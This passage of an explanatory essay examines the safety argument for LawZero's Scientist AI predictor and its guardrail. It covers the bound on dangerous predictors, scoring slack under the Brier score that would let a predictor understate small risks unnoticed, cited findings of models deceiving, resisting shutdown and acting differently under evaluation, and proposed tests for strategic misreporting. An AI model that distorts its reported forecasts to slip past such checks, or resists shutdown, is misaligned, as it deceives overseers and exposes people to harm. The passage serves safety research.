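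A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a fixed limit over the whole deployment, even with this guardrail in place. The argument concerns harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause. To cause one, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many queries in a coordinated way.

The next step is to group all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network starts with random weights. Let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

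chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C · R, so the average over all bands is also at most C · R. If R were 10⁻¹² and training raised the share a millionfold (C = 10⁶), the chance would be at most one in a million.

This argument doesn't require training to remove all slack. A band contains honest and dishonest predictors that the training loss doesn't distinguish, and the claim is that very few of them are dangerous.

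### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rarity with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose serious harm requires the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

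They also give a geometric version, which treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per query. Suppose the space has 1,000 dimensions, ten of which matter for a particular harm, and the direction is random. On average, 1% of the squared error falls in those ten dimensions. Under their formula, the chance that at least 5% falls there is at most about one in a billion.

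Both calculations assume that errors are scattered at random. But one network produces every answer, so a single flaw can affect thousands of queries. If one predictor in 1,000 in some band consistently underestimated a certain harm, and this made it dangerous, R would be at least 0.001. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be so rare if the training loss hardly penalises the harmful errors.

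The choice of score therefore matters. Suppose an answer would raise the risk of harm from 0.1% to 1%, an increase of 2.3 in log-odds. If a predictor reports a risk of 0.1% with or without the answer, the guardrail will detect no increase and release the answer. The Brier score barely penalises this misreport, so a predictor could make it on every safety query with an average regret below 0.0001. The log score penalises it much more heavily. The theorem allows any loss whose only minimum is the posterior, so it covers losses that penalise coordinated understatement of small risks very little.

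The design also partly addresses the problem of rare cases by requiring that queries about safety make up at least a set share of the training weight. If that share is 5% and the overall average regret is 0.0001, the average regret on safety queries is at most 0.002. Under the Brier score, this limits the root-mean-square distortion on those queries to 4.5 percentage points, although the distortion could still be much larger on unusual kinds of safety query.

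| Premise | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C · R | Proved, if C is finite |
| The exact posterior treats futures alike if the prior can't distinguish them | Proved |
| Training contains no signal about the consequences of forecasts | Required of the design |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band | Argued |
| Training doesn't greatly increase their share | Argued |
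| The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| Nobody has rigged the data or the prior to cause harm | Assumed |

A finite C doesn't by itself make the bound useful, because C · R could still exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, so they propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accordingly describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

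The paper also gives a simpler argument that doesn't need C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and its guarded answers become as safe as the posterior's. But the argument holds only in the limit, when no slack is left.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that accuracy itself may favour goal-directed systems. *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist (roughly, a system that chooses what to do by its results), because consequentialists are more general than rules of thumb. A commenter replied that developers make predictors by fitting them to past observations and then extrapolating, which doesn't require an agent that tries to make its predictions come true.

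Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever produces the false answers, sustained harm requires a structured pattern of errors that is rare in each loss band and that training doesn't reward. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because if general problem-solving ability tends to come with aims, rewarding accuracy would indirectly make dangerous predictors more common, and C could be large. Their definition of C covers such indirect effects, but they argue that the effects are small without proving it.

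A model may also work out things internally that its answers don't reveal, and getting it to report them is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Scientist AI's Explainer component proposes statements in ordinary language that bear on a question. The predictor gives each statement a probability and uses these probabilities in the final answer. If an explanation doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities should therefore be inconsistent, which increases the training loss. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because some internal knowledge may not translate into words. False forecasts would also pass this check if they were consistent with one another.

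The line between a predictor and an agent is also hard to draw. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues contrast a chess engine, which prefers winning to losing, with an ordinary classifier, which they say has no goal. But a classifier that rates chess moves will play chess if someone always makes the move it rates highest. LawZero therefore limits its safety argument to hidden aims in the predictor itself. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents that people build around the predictor.

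*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* calls it philosophically difficult to want an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. The 2026 design models the effects of the predictor's published forecasts but keeps those effects out of the training signal. This requires the model to predict accurately what would happen if it gave various answers, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as an open problem.

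### Where the two sides part

The results of Li and Teng and Suwandi are compatible with LawZero's argument. Those results concern the worst predictor with a given average loss, whereas Bengio and colleagues ask what share of predictors with that loss are dangerous. Every level of average loss could include a disastrous predictor that training would almost never find.

The worst case matters more if something searches for it. A planner can do this by choosing the action with the highest predicted payoff, even if the predictor has no aims. Training could too, if the features that reduce the loss tend to come with harmful errors. LawZero's argument depends on that tendency being weak.

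Existing experiments show that training often produces errors that are correlated across many questions. Standard GRPO pushed forecasts to extremes in every category, but this was due to a shifted optimum, which LawZero's design excludes. The Beta(8,8) reward still left forecasts poorly calibrated, even though it is strictly proper. There is no sign that these errors served an aim, but they do suggest that the errors remaining after training are poorly modeled as independent and random. LawZero would have a stronger case if it showed that harmful patterns are rare even among correlated errors.

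### Telling a misreport from an error

Since the score can't identify a strategic misreport, a tester needs other evidence.

| Cause of the false forecast | Do the model's bets match its report? | Does the report change with what the model stands to gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Yes | No |
| Fixed habit of overstating | No | No |
| Strategic misreport | No, unless the model also distorts its bets | Yes |

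Neither Smolin and Wilder's study nor the experiments on training with proper scores tested whether a model deliberately uses scoring slack to distort its forecasts for gain. Smolin and Wilder compared stated probabilities with decisions and bets to test whether a single belief could explain a model's answers. The training experiments didn't measure beliefs separately from forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues cite experiments from other settings in which models behaved deceptively or resisted being shut down, and others in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. These findings make it more plausible that a model could have an aim and behave differently when nobody is testing it, but they don't show that models deliberately distort probabilities by amounts too small for a score to detect.

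An experimenter could give a model the same question and evidence twice, changing only what a high forecast would gain, such as approval for a plan. Comparing the two forecasts doesn't require knowing the outcome. If repeated forecasts on the same question have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 800 questions would be enough to detect an average shift of one point at two standard errors. The direct test against outcomes would need 10,000 resolved questions. If the model is responding to the gain, rewarding low forecasts instead should reverse the shift.

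The experimenter could also offer the model bets whose results don't affect the plan. If the model's bets stay the same while its reports change, its belief probably hasn't changed. If both change, the model may have changed its mind, or it may be distorting both.

Researchers could also look for evidence inside the network by training a probe, a small model that estimates a quantity from the network's internal activity. If the probe forecast outcomes better than the network's stated probabilities, the network would contain useful information that was missing from its reports. But this wouldn't show that the network was withholding the information, because it might have failed to use it.

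Changing the penalty for inaccuracy would test more directly whether a model exploits slack. The experimenter could state the penalty in the instructions and leave the model's weights unchanged. If a forecaster gains the same amount from each extra point of distortion and weighs that gain against its Brier score, it should shift its report half as far when the penalty doubles. A fixed habit of overstating would produce the same shift at every penalty. A shift that shrank as predicted would show that the distortion depends on the gain and the penalty, which distinguishes a strategic misreport from an error. It wouldn't prove conscious planning, because training might have taught the model to make this trade-off automatically.
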